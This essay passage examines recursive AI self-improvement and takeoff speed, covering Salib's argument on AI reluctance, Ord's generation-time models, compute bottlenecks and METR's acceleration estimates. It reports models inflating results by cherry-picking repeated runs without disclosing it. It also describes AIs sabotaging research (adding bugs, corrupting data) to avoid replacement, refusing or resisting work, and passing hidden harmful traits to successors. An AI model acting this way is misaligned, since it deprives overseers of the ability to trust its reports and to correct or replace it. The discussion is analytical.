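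Such boundaries don't require a complicated network. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) produced them by adding a ripple to a simple function and repeatedly stepping downhill on it. The boundary became fractal once the ripple was strong enough to create extra dips.

In *Mapping the Edge of Chaos*, Torkamandi (2025) repeated the experiment with a small version of the kind of network behind today's language models. The network had 95,973 adjustable numbers and learned to predict the next character in Shakespeare. The map of learning rates showed a stable region where training worked. The region's border looked equally irregular at several magnifications, down to differences of about 10⁻¹¹ in the learning rates.

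Torkamandi counted a run as successful only if its final error fell below a fixed cut-off and it met two other conditions. Some of the runs counted as failures had learned a little, and one completed "To be or not to be" with a string of common short words. Part of the border between success and failure may therefore separate good training from mediocre training, and a sharp cut-off can make small random differences look like sudden changes. Sohl-Dickstein's maps are better evidence that training actually breaks down.

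Neither set of maps is much evidence about whether an AI's aims would drift. A failed training run is easy to notice, and developers can return to a checkpoint and choose safer settings. Sohl-Dickstein points out that the best settings are often close to the edge of instability, so an AI tuning its successor's training would tend to search there. It might waste many runs, which would use up time and computing power but wouldn't change the successor's aims.

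A more relevant danger is that one model can pass traits to another without anyone noticing. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, gave a language model a liking for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They trained a second model on the lists, which never mentioned owls. The second model then named the owl its favourite animal about 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. Harmful tendencies spread in the same way. The effect generally appeared only when both models started from the same base model.

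This could help or harm an AI trying to preserve its aims. A successor built from the same base model might inherit good aims more fully than its training data would suggest, but it would also inherit hidden flaws that nobody could find by reading the data. The experiments show that traits persist from one model to the next, but not whether they would get stronger over many generations.

Researchers have measured how errors in accuracy, but not in aims, build up over several generations of models. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained each language model on text written by the one before, and quality steadily declined. Keeping a tenth of the original human text in every round made the decline much smaller. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, proved that in a simple statistical model,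 the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each generation's data replaces the last, but stays below a fixed limit if the original data remains in the mix.

An AI's aims have no equally convenient original to check against, because people disagree about what those aims should be and can't write them all down. Developers may also detect a change without understanding it. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI reported that an unwanted behaviour had grown in one of its models during training, and the company had not found the exact cause.

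### Would fear of drift stop an AI?

An AI that understood these dangers might decide not to build a successor at all, as Salib (2024) argues in detail in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*. The usual case for fearing advanced AI is that a very capable system could have almost any goal, that it would probably seek power and resources whatever its goal was, and that nobody knows how to give it the right one. Salib argues that an AI would have the same reasons to fear its successor. When he writes of an AI's fears and wishes, he means only that it would act as if it had them.

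In his main example, an AI that makes paperclips builds a more powerful system to collect steel for it. The new system starts by taking apart the hardware the first one runs on. The paperclip AI might try to avoid this by giving its successor a copy of its own goal. But if that goal is to make as many paperclips as possible itself, the successor becomes a rival that wants to make all the paperclips.

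The AI could go further and train its successor with the same reward calculation, so that whatever rewarded one also rewarded the other. Salib thinks this would fail too, because a system often learns to value something that merely accompanied the reward. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which required a key. Keys were scarce during training. When the researchers later provided twice as many keys as chests, the AI collected all the keys before opening the last chest, as though keys were valuable in themselves.

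A paperclip AI might similarly have learned to love bending metal. Its successor might find that casting paperclips in moulds earned more reward, and learn to love casting. The successor would be better as measured by the reward, but the parent would see it as a disaster because the parent cares about bending. The parent can't simply pass on its love of bending, because that is spread across billions of numbers that nobody knows how to interpret.

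Salib argues that whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognizing the danger, improving itself, and making a successor share its goals. He expects them to arrive in that order, from easiest to hardest. Most people can understand the danger from a film, few can improve on the best AI, and nobody has worked out how to give a powerful AI the right goals. An AI with roughly human abilities would therefore see the danger before it could avoid it. Salib predicts that progress would level off for a while around that level, "at least if AIs have their way".

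He also considers what would happen if he were wrong about the order. If AI systems learned to control their successors' goals before they could improve themselves, they would have no reason to fear self-improvement. But that would mean controlling those goals was easier than people think, so humans would probably soon learn to do it too.

A solution that lets an AI pass on its own goals might not help people give an AI theirs. Making paperclips is much simpler to specify than human welfare, so an AI with a simple goal might be confident in its successor long before people could be confident in either AI. Salib's argument would then imply more restraint from AI systems with complicated, humane goals than from those with simple ones.

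An AI could also become much more capable with little risk to its goals by running on faster chips, gathering better data or building tools for particular jobs. Salib replies that such improvements are limited, that an AI building its own chip factory would attract attention, and that a mind running at enormous speed might develop different goals. These are reasons for caution, but they give little reason to expect a plateau at the human level, since speed alone could take an AI well past it.

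Competition could push even a cautious AI to improve itself. Goertzel argues that in a struggle between powerful AI systems, the winners would probably be those free to build the strongest successor they could, whether or not it resembled them. An AI that insisted on preserving its goals would have fewer designs to choose from. He doesn't think such a struggle is very likely, but a few reckless systems would be enough to put pressure on the cautious ones.

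Salib answers that AI systems might cooperate better than people do. They could show each other their code to prove that they meant to keep an agreement, and exact copies could predict one another's decisions. Only a few systems might also be capable of self-improvement at first, and each may prefer to hold back as long as it trusts the others to do the same.

But he acknowledges that one AI might not be able to understand another's code. An AI that could read a rival's code well enough to trust it might also be able to read its successor's code, which would make self-improvement much less risky for it. The expectation that there will be only a few capable systems looks weaker in late 2026, because several companies are running large teams of AI agents.

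An AI also has to compare building a successor with what would happen if it didn't. Salib notes that developers usually stop running old models once they have better ones. Suppose an AI thought its own successor had a 60 percent chance of sharing its goals, while its developers' planned replacement had only a 10 percent chance. Building the successor would then be the better option, despite the 40 percent risk of failure. Salib sees replacement as a reason for AI systems to sabotage human research, for example by adding bugs or corrupting data, but the same threat could make them hurry to build their own successors.

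Some AI systems may not care what their successors want. An AI whose only aim is to finish today's task may design next year's model if that is the task. Goertzel suspects that self-preservation is a human and animal concern that people project onto machines. If AI systems differ in how much they care, the cautious ones will stay as they are while the indifferent ones build successors. After a few generations, the most advanced systems would mostly descend from the indifferent ones.

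Yudkowsky recommends leaving aside reluctant agents when estimating how fast self-improvement could go. Someone can always imagine an agent that declines to do something, but this doesn't show how quickly a willing one could improve. On a Lawfare podcast about his paper, Salib said that the risk of recursive self-improvement should be "somewhat lower" than in the standard story if AI systems recognize the danger first.

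The most practical objection is that AI systems don't currently decide whether to improve themselves. Salib accepts that developers might push AI beyond the human level, perhaps with narrow tools that have no idea of their own goals. He doesn't count this as self-improvement, but under Ord's broader definition it is already part of the loop. When Salib wrote the paper, he judged that GPT-4 was not yet very good at AI research. AI now does a growing share of that research, and METR found that progress at Anthropic was speeding up, with no sign of a plateau. Salib could still be right about what AI systems would choose, but their reluctance would matter little while the choice isn't theirs.

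Developers could also train a reluctant model to cooperate or give the work to a different one. An AI could resist only if it could refuse effectively or sabotage the work without being caught. By then its developers would have lost much of their control over it, and the AI's fear of its successor would be a poor substitute for that control.

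## Does the need for trial and error limit the speed of a takeoff?

An AI that is willing to build a successor still has to find a design that works. If that takes trial and error, faster or better thinking might do little to speed up a takeoff, because the AI would spend most of its time waiting for results.

### Research as exploration

Lawrence, who expects unpredictability to put an upper limit on intelligence, also objects that Bostrom treats AI research as a set of journeys to known destinations, where progress depends mainly on the money and effort put into each one. Lawrence compares research instead to the voyage of Columbus, who was looking for a short route to Asia, reached America, and never understood what he had found. He also cites Jules Verne, who correctly guessed in 1865 that Americans would be first to reach the Moon but imagined that an enormous gun would launch them there.

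A cleverer explorer might choose better directions but would still have to make the voyage. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, turns this idea into a simple model. A researcher faces a pool of possible experiments, and a fraction r of them would lead to progress. With probability β the researcher picks the best one, and otherwise picks at random. The chance that the next experiment leads to progress is therefore

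β + (1 − β) × r

Greater intelligence means a higher β, but it doesn't make experiments shorter. Suppose one experiment in ten would lead to progress. An ordinary researcher with a β of 0.1 succeeds 19 percent of the time, and a superintelligent one with a β of 0.9 succeeds 91 percent of the time, so the superintelligent researcher makes progress about 4.8 times as fast. As useful experiments become rarer, this advantage approaches a limit of nine times, the ratio of the two βs.

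The length of each test also made a large difference in Luuk's simulations. A researcher who always chose perfectly finished in 9.4 units of time when each test took 1 unit, as it might on a computer, but needed 902 units when each test took 100, as it might in a laboratory.

In another pair of simulations, adding a large number of useless experiments raised the superintelligent researcher's advantage from 1.8 times to 7.5 times. The advantage grew only because the ordinary researcher slowed down much more than the superintelligent one, which took 13 steps instead of 12. Luuk concludes that a large advantage over people does not necessarily mean rapid progress.

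The ninefold limit depends heavily on the assumption that ordinary researchers already pick the best experiment a tenth of the time. If they picked it about once in a thousand tries, the limit would be about 1,000, and in the simulations the advantage reached 82. Nobody has measured β for real scientists. The model also fixes the length of each test, but a smarter researcher might find a quicker test or one that answers several questions at once.

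Luuk accepts that purely digital work is an exception, since tests can run at computer speed and in parallel. The argument therefore applies better to what a superintelligence might do in the physical world, such as inventing a new manufacturing technology, than to AI research, which happens largely inside computers.

### Chollet's argument and Yudkowsky's reply

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras software for building neural networks, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) quotes the essay at length and answers it point by point.

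Chollet argues that a brain can do little by itself. A brilliant person born 10,000 years ago had no writing, little knowledge to learn from and few hard problems to practise on. Modern researchers achieve more because they have books, computers and the results of earlier experiments. Chollet thinks that this environment, not the brain, limits intelligence today. He thinks the same would be true for an AI, so it could not design a better AI alone, just as a single person could not, and civilization as a whole would have to do it over a long time.

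Chollet adds that self-improving loops are already common. For example, factory robots help make better factory robots, and investors reinvest their profits. He says such loops don't explode because some other part of the system always becomes a bottleneck. He thinks science is the closest existing thing to a self-improving AI, and argues that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, despite much better tools.

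Yudkowsky agrees that any intelligence needs some experience of its environment, but argues that this doesn't mean it needs a lot. His example is AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself to play Go and far surpassed the best human players within three days.

Yudkowsky also imagines AI researchers who think 1,000 times faster than normal but can't run any new experiments in physics or biology. He suggests that progress might speed up only 50 times, because the researchers would often have to wait for their computers. At that rate, a decade of progress would take about ten weeks.

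AlphaGo Zero is a favourable example for him because games of Go give quick, clear results, while training a leading AI model can take months. The figure of 50 is also a guess. But the thought experiment raises the right question, which is how much of the gain from faster thinking would be lost to waiting.

Yudkowsky mostly accepts that recent science has progressed at a steady rate, which he blames on the way people organize research. But whether progress looks steady also depends on the scale used to measure it, and physics has no agreed scale. Ord points out that chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, but the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

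Chollet's point about bottlenecks has better support in the history of computer chips. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that doubling the number of components on a chip took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The number of human researchers can't keep growing like that forever, but AI researchers might multiply much faster, because developers can copy them as long as there are enough chips to run them.

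### What evolution did without foresight

Elsewhere, Yudkowsky points out that natural selection produced human intelligence with no foresight. Random mutations became more common when they helped organisms survive and reproduce. A process can therefore produce something far more intelligent than anything before it without predicting or understanding the result. This is a strong argument against the view that an AI must foresee what its successor will be like before it can build one.

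Evolution gives less reason to expect trial and error to be fast. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated at least six million years ago, which is more than 200,000 human generations. Natural selection also acted on changes in many individuals at once.

Even a little foresight can make the search for better designs much faster. Evolution generally keeps only changes that help straight away, and Yudkowsky notes that animals never evolved wheels or steel bones because no series of small, useful steps led to them. Engineers can work towards a design that is useless until it is finished.

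When Yudkowsky and Hanson debated fast takeoff in 2008, they disagreed about how far such foresight could take a single AI project. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights might put one project far ahead of everyone else. Hanson expected progress to come from many small improvements, which different people would discover in different places and nobody could plan in advance. If Hanson is right, one brilliant insight would not be enough for a takeoff, but a company running thousands of AI researchers could also look for small improvements in thousands of places.

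The speed of such a search depends heavily on how long each round takes. A human generation takes about 25 years, while each generation of splitting atoms in a nuclear explosion takes around a hundred-millionth of a second. Human evolution and nuclear explosions are both feedback loops, and this difference is a large part of why human evolution took millions of years and a nuclear explosion is over almost instantly.

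### When does growth reach infinity?

Ord's paper examines how the length of the loop affects an intelligence explosion. It begins with a simpler model that leaves the loop's length out:

dA/dt = f(A)

Here A is AI capability, and f(A) is how fast an AI of that capability improves. If f(A) = kA, where k is a constant, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. If f(A) = A², each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's speed explosion, so A reaches infinity on a definite date, which is called a finite-time singularity.

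To find out whether a given f leads to a singularity, we can add up the time that each small improvement takes. An improvement of size dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the total time to reach infinity from a starting capability A₀ is

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

There is a singularity if this total is finite and the rate f(A) always stays above zero, because growth would stop if the rate reached zero.

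Growth can be faster than exponential without leading to a singularity. Ord's main example is f(A) = A × log(A), using the natural logarithm. The solution is

A(t) = A₀^(e^t)

which means that A squares itself every 0.69 units of time. Starting from 2, it goes to 4, then 16, 256 and 65,536. The nth doubling takes roughly 1/n units of time, and the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … eventually passes any number. So although the doublings keep getting shorter, infinitely many of them take infinitely long.

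Growth like this could occur if A were the number of AI researchers and each became slightly more productive as the total increased, because they could use one another's discoveries. Ord shows that in this simple model, only a narrow range of growth rates lies between exponential growth and a singularity. If ideas became a little harder to find, growth could easily fall below that range.

Many recent models come from economics. Ord describes one by Tom Davidson and colleagues (2026), in which A is the efficiency of AI software and AI can do research as well as people can. It builds on a standard equation for the growth of ideas:

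dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is how productive it is. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and is different from the β in Luuk's model.

If AI does all the research, then L = C × A, where C is the amount of computing power. Doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. Substituting this into the equation gives

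dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

With C fixed, there is a singularity if λ is greater than β, meaning that the benefit of having more AI researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Ord notes that this models how much AI labour is available, not how intelligent the AI is.

### Why generation time matters

All these equations treat improvement as continuous, as though an AI could use every tiny gain the moment it appeared. In practice, each AI has to finish building the next one before the next one can help. Ord therefore replaces the smooth curve with steps:

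A(n+1) = A(n) + f(A(n))

where A(n) is the capability after n trips around the loop. If every trip takes the same time, no choice of f can produce a singularity. By any given date the loop has run only a finite number of times, and each run has added only a finite amount. With f(A) = A², for example, growth is still faster than exponential, but it never reaches infinity.

A singularity is possible only if the trips get shorter. Let T(n) be the generation time of the nth trip. Ord proves that there is a singularity if, and only if, two conditions hold:

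1. The sum T(1) + T(2) + T(3) + … is finite.
2. Capability grows without limit as the number of trips increases.

Meeting one condition cannot make up for failing the other. If the generation time falls as 1/n, there is no singularity even if each trip multiplies A by 2^A, because the generation times add up to infinity. If the generation time falls slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, there is a singularity even if the nth trip adds only 1/n to A.

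If the generation time has a fixed minimum, capability therefore stays finite at every date, even if its doubling time keeps shrinking. For example, capability might double in a year, then in a month, then in a day, because each generation brings a larger gain than the last.

### A worked example

Suppose each generation of AI is twice as capable as the one before, so that ten generations bring a 1,024-fold gain. The first generation takes 90 days. The table shows how long all ten take under different assumptions.

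| Generation time | Time for ten generations | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Always 90 days | 900 days | Capability doubles every 90 days |
| Halves every time | Just under 180 days | Singularity at day 180 |
| Halves until it reaches a floor of 10 days | About 229 days | Capability doubles every 10 days |
| 30 days of experiments, plus 60 days of other work that halves every time | About 420 days | Capability doubles roughly every 30 days |

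In the third row, the first four generations take 90, 45, 22.5 and 11.25 days, and the other six take 10 days each. The 10-day floor removes the singularity but delays the tenth generation by only seven weeks. From the fifth generation on, growth is exponential but still extremely fast, since a system that doubles in capability every 10 days improves about a thousandfold in 100 days.

The last row shows the effect of trial and error more directly. In this row, faster thinking shortens the planning, programming and analysis, but not the experiments. The experiments take up a third of the first generation and almost all of the tenth. Even so, ten generations take less than half as long as they would at a constant 90 days each.

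These examples assume that capability keeps doubling, which may be too generous. If an AI makes training twice as efficient, its developers can train a similar model in half the time or a better one in the same time, but can't get the full benefit of both. Very short generations might therefore bring smaller gains.

### Where growth would stop

Ord doesn't expect capability to become infinite, and doubts that anyone working on these models does. The singularity marks a date by which the model must have stopped describing reality. He thinks generation times are very unlikely to fall to zero. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades, and improving the main training process takes months. An AI can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but those tools are only a small part of what makes a system good at research. Such improvements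 would probably run out quickly if nothing else changed.

Capability could also reach a ceiling. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn new facts, and Ord notes that it might find some predictions impossible in chaotic systems or when dealing with other agents. Growth might stop much sooner because of the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available data, or because of some weakness in the AI that started the process. Ord warns against assuming that an intelligence explosion would continue until it produced a perfectly rational being.

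He thinks a plausible intelligence explosion would pass through several phases. Progress is exponential while people do the research. As AI takes over, generation times fall and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once generation times reach their minimum, growth is exponential again, but at a much higher rate. Finally, capability approaches its ceiling and growth levels off.

In this account, the need for experiments limits the speed of the explosion but doesn't prevent it, and the result could still be dangerous. Ord observes that if AI only made research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, the world would have to cope with a decade's worth of AI progress every year.

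### Can AI make experiments shorter?

AI can sometimes replace an experiment with a calculation. In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky suggested that an advanced AI might solve protein folding, the problem of working out a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. Three years later, DeepMind's AlphaFold could predict the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods, which can take months or years for one protein. This made further experiments less necessary, but AlphaFold had learned from about 170,000 structures that scientists had worked out by experiment.

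Calculation can't replace every experiment. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but, as Luuk points out, did not detect it until 2012. They needed a particle accelerator powerful enough to produce it.

AI developers can save time in several ways. They can test an idea on a small model first, since a large model's average performance is often predictable from smaller ones. They can stop a training run that is going badly, or try many ideas at once. But running tests in parallel doesn't help when the choice of the next test depends on the result of the last one.

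Developers can also improve a finished model without training a new one from scratch. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues examined ways of doing this, such as teaching a model to use tools or giving it better prompts. Most of these improved performance on the relevant test more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, usually for less than 1 percent of the original training cost. These loops of trial and error are much shorter than a full training run, though Ord's point that short loops may soon run out of improvements applies here too.

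Full training runs could also get shorter. Ord describes work by Daniel Eth and Davidson (2025) on AI systems that make their own training more efficient, so that each generation arrives sooner than the last. Eth and Davidson don't claim that this could go on indefinitely, and Ord expects the training time to reach a minimum.

### Will computing power be the bottleneck?

Trying many ideas at once requires a lot of chips, so a company may not be able to run enough experiments even if each one is quick. This matters less if more or better researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power.

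Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If AI does the work of 100 times as many researchers but computing power stays the same, progress becomes about 13 times faster. Most of the extra labour is wasted for lack of chips, but there is no fixed limit on the speed. A harsher assumption is that testing each idea takes a certain amount of computing power. Extra researchers then add nothing if a company is already using all its chips for tests.

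In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily labour could replace computing power in AI research. Labour could easily replace computing power in their basic model, but hardly at all in a version where useful experiments had to grow along with the largest models.

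The data therefore don't settle the question, because the answer depends on which version is right. The estimates are also uncertain because they use records from only four companies. The main question is whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If they can, each improvement in efficiency lets them run more experiments on the same chips, and an intelligence explosion driven by software alone looks possible. If important ideas work only in the largest models, or fail only there, experiments will keep getting more expensive as AI advances.

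### Evidence from AI research

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether AI could do a whole research project. They asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, to invent a better way of training a language model after its initial training. They compared the results with a recent method invented by people, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Neither AI had seen this method. Each AI could use 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips but had no internet access.

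Neither Sol nor Fable 5 found a method comparable to the human one. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. After Owen and Bye adjusted for that, the figure was 15 percent. Sol's method also seemed to rely on existing ideas. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also reported inflated results. When they stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best scores. If scores vary by about one point by chance, the best of ten identical runs will typically be about a point and a half above average. Both models acknowledged in their records that keeping the best scores would make their methods look better than they were. Sol didn't mention the repeated runs in its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing.

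Running experiments faster helps little if an AI reports lucky results as progress. If it built its successor on those results, it would keep useless changes, and having people check everything would add to the generation time. More recent models, which had probably seen the human method during training, did better but still didn't fully solve the task. Owen and Bye infer that AI has trouble both inventing ideas and carrying them out. These failures show the weaknesses of particular models on one task, not a lasting limit on trial and error, and Owen and Bye expect rapid improvement.

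AI can speed up research long before it can do all of it. METR spent eleven weeks studying this at Anthropic, and its main measure combined the results of many tests of AI capability. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure was 1.4 when METR included models from other developers.

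Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This counts against the idea that the need for experiments has already stopped AI from speeding up research. But much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, on which trial and error works best. Bottlenecks may also be hard to see until other parts of the work become much faster, as in the last row of the table.

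Part of the acceleration may also have come from running more experiments. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models didn't explain the acceleration. But Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had good reason to buy more computing power for testing ideas as AI made its researchers more productive. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling labour alone speeds up progress by 46 percent, while doubling both labour and computing power doubles the speed of progress. Taking the extra computing power into account, Tadepalli estimates that AI's share of the acceleration falls from METR's 80 percent to less than half.

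If so, an AI-driven takeoff would depend more on the supply of chips than METR's estimate suggests. It would also be easier to slow down. Tadepalli sees his result as a reason for rules that restrict computing power for research.

None of these figures can show whether progress is heading towards a singularity. Ord proves that measurements over a limited period can't settle this without strong assumptions about what happens later. Capability could grow by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next, 30 percent the month after, and so on forever without producing a singularity, even though the first few months might look like the start of one. A doubling in the speed of progress also doesn't show whether each generation is arriving sooner or bringing a larger gain.

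Ord suggests that governments require leading AI companies to report their generation times. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three other measures: how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These measures could help explain any speedup in progress, but they don't measure generation time directly.

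### A deliberate delay

If experiments don't slow the loop enough, governments could slow it by law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help to build the next one. In Ord's terms, the wait would set a minimum generation time, so it would rule out a singularity for as long as companies complied.

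In the worked example, suppose that each generation takes half as long to build as the last, but each new model has to wait before it starts on the next. Ten generations would take about 720 days with a 60-day wait and 990 days with a 90-day wait, compared with just under 180 days with no wait. If building a model took no time, capability could still grow by a factor of 68 in a year with the 60-day wait, or 17 with the 90-day wait.

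A fixed delay affects the fastest systems most. In Luuk's simulations of digital research, requiring approval for some steps cut a superintelligent researcher's advantage over an ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. The delay made less difference to the ordinary researcher, who was already losing a lot of time to failed experiments.

AI could still improve despite the wait. Older models could keep doing research, and a company might release a series of slightly stronger models, none of which counted as "much stronger". Companies in countries without the rule would not have to wait.

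The delay would give people time for their own trial and error. They could test each new model and correct any faults before it influenced the design of the next. Two or three months might be enough to find a fault that shows up in ordinary use, but not one that appears only after a year or only in a more capable successor.
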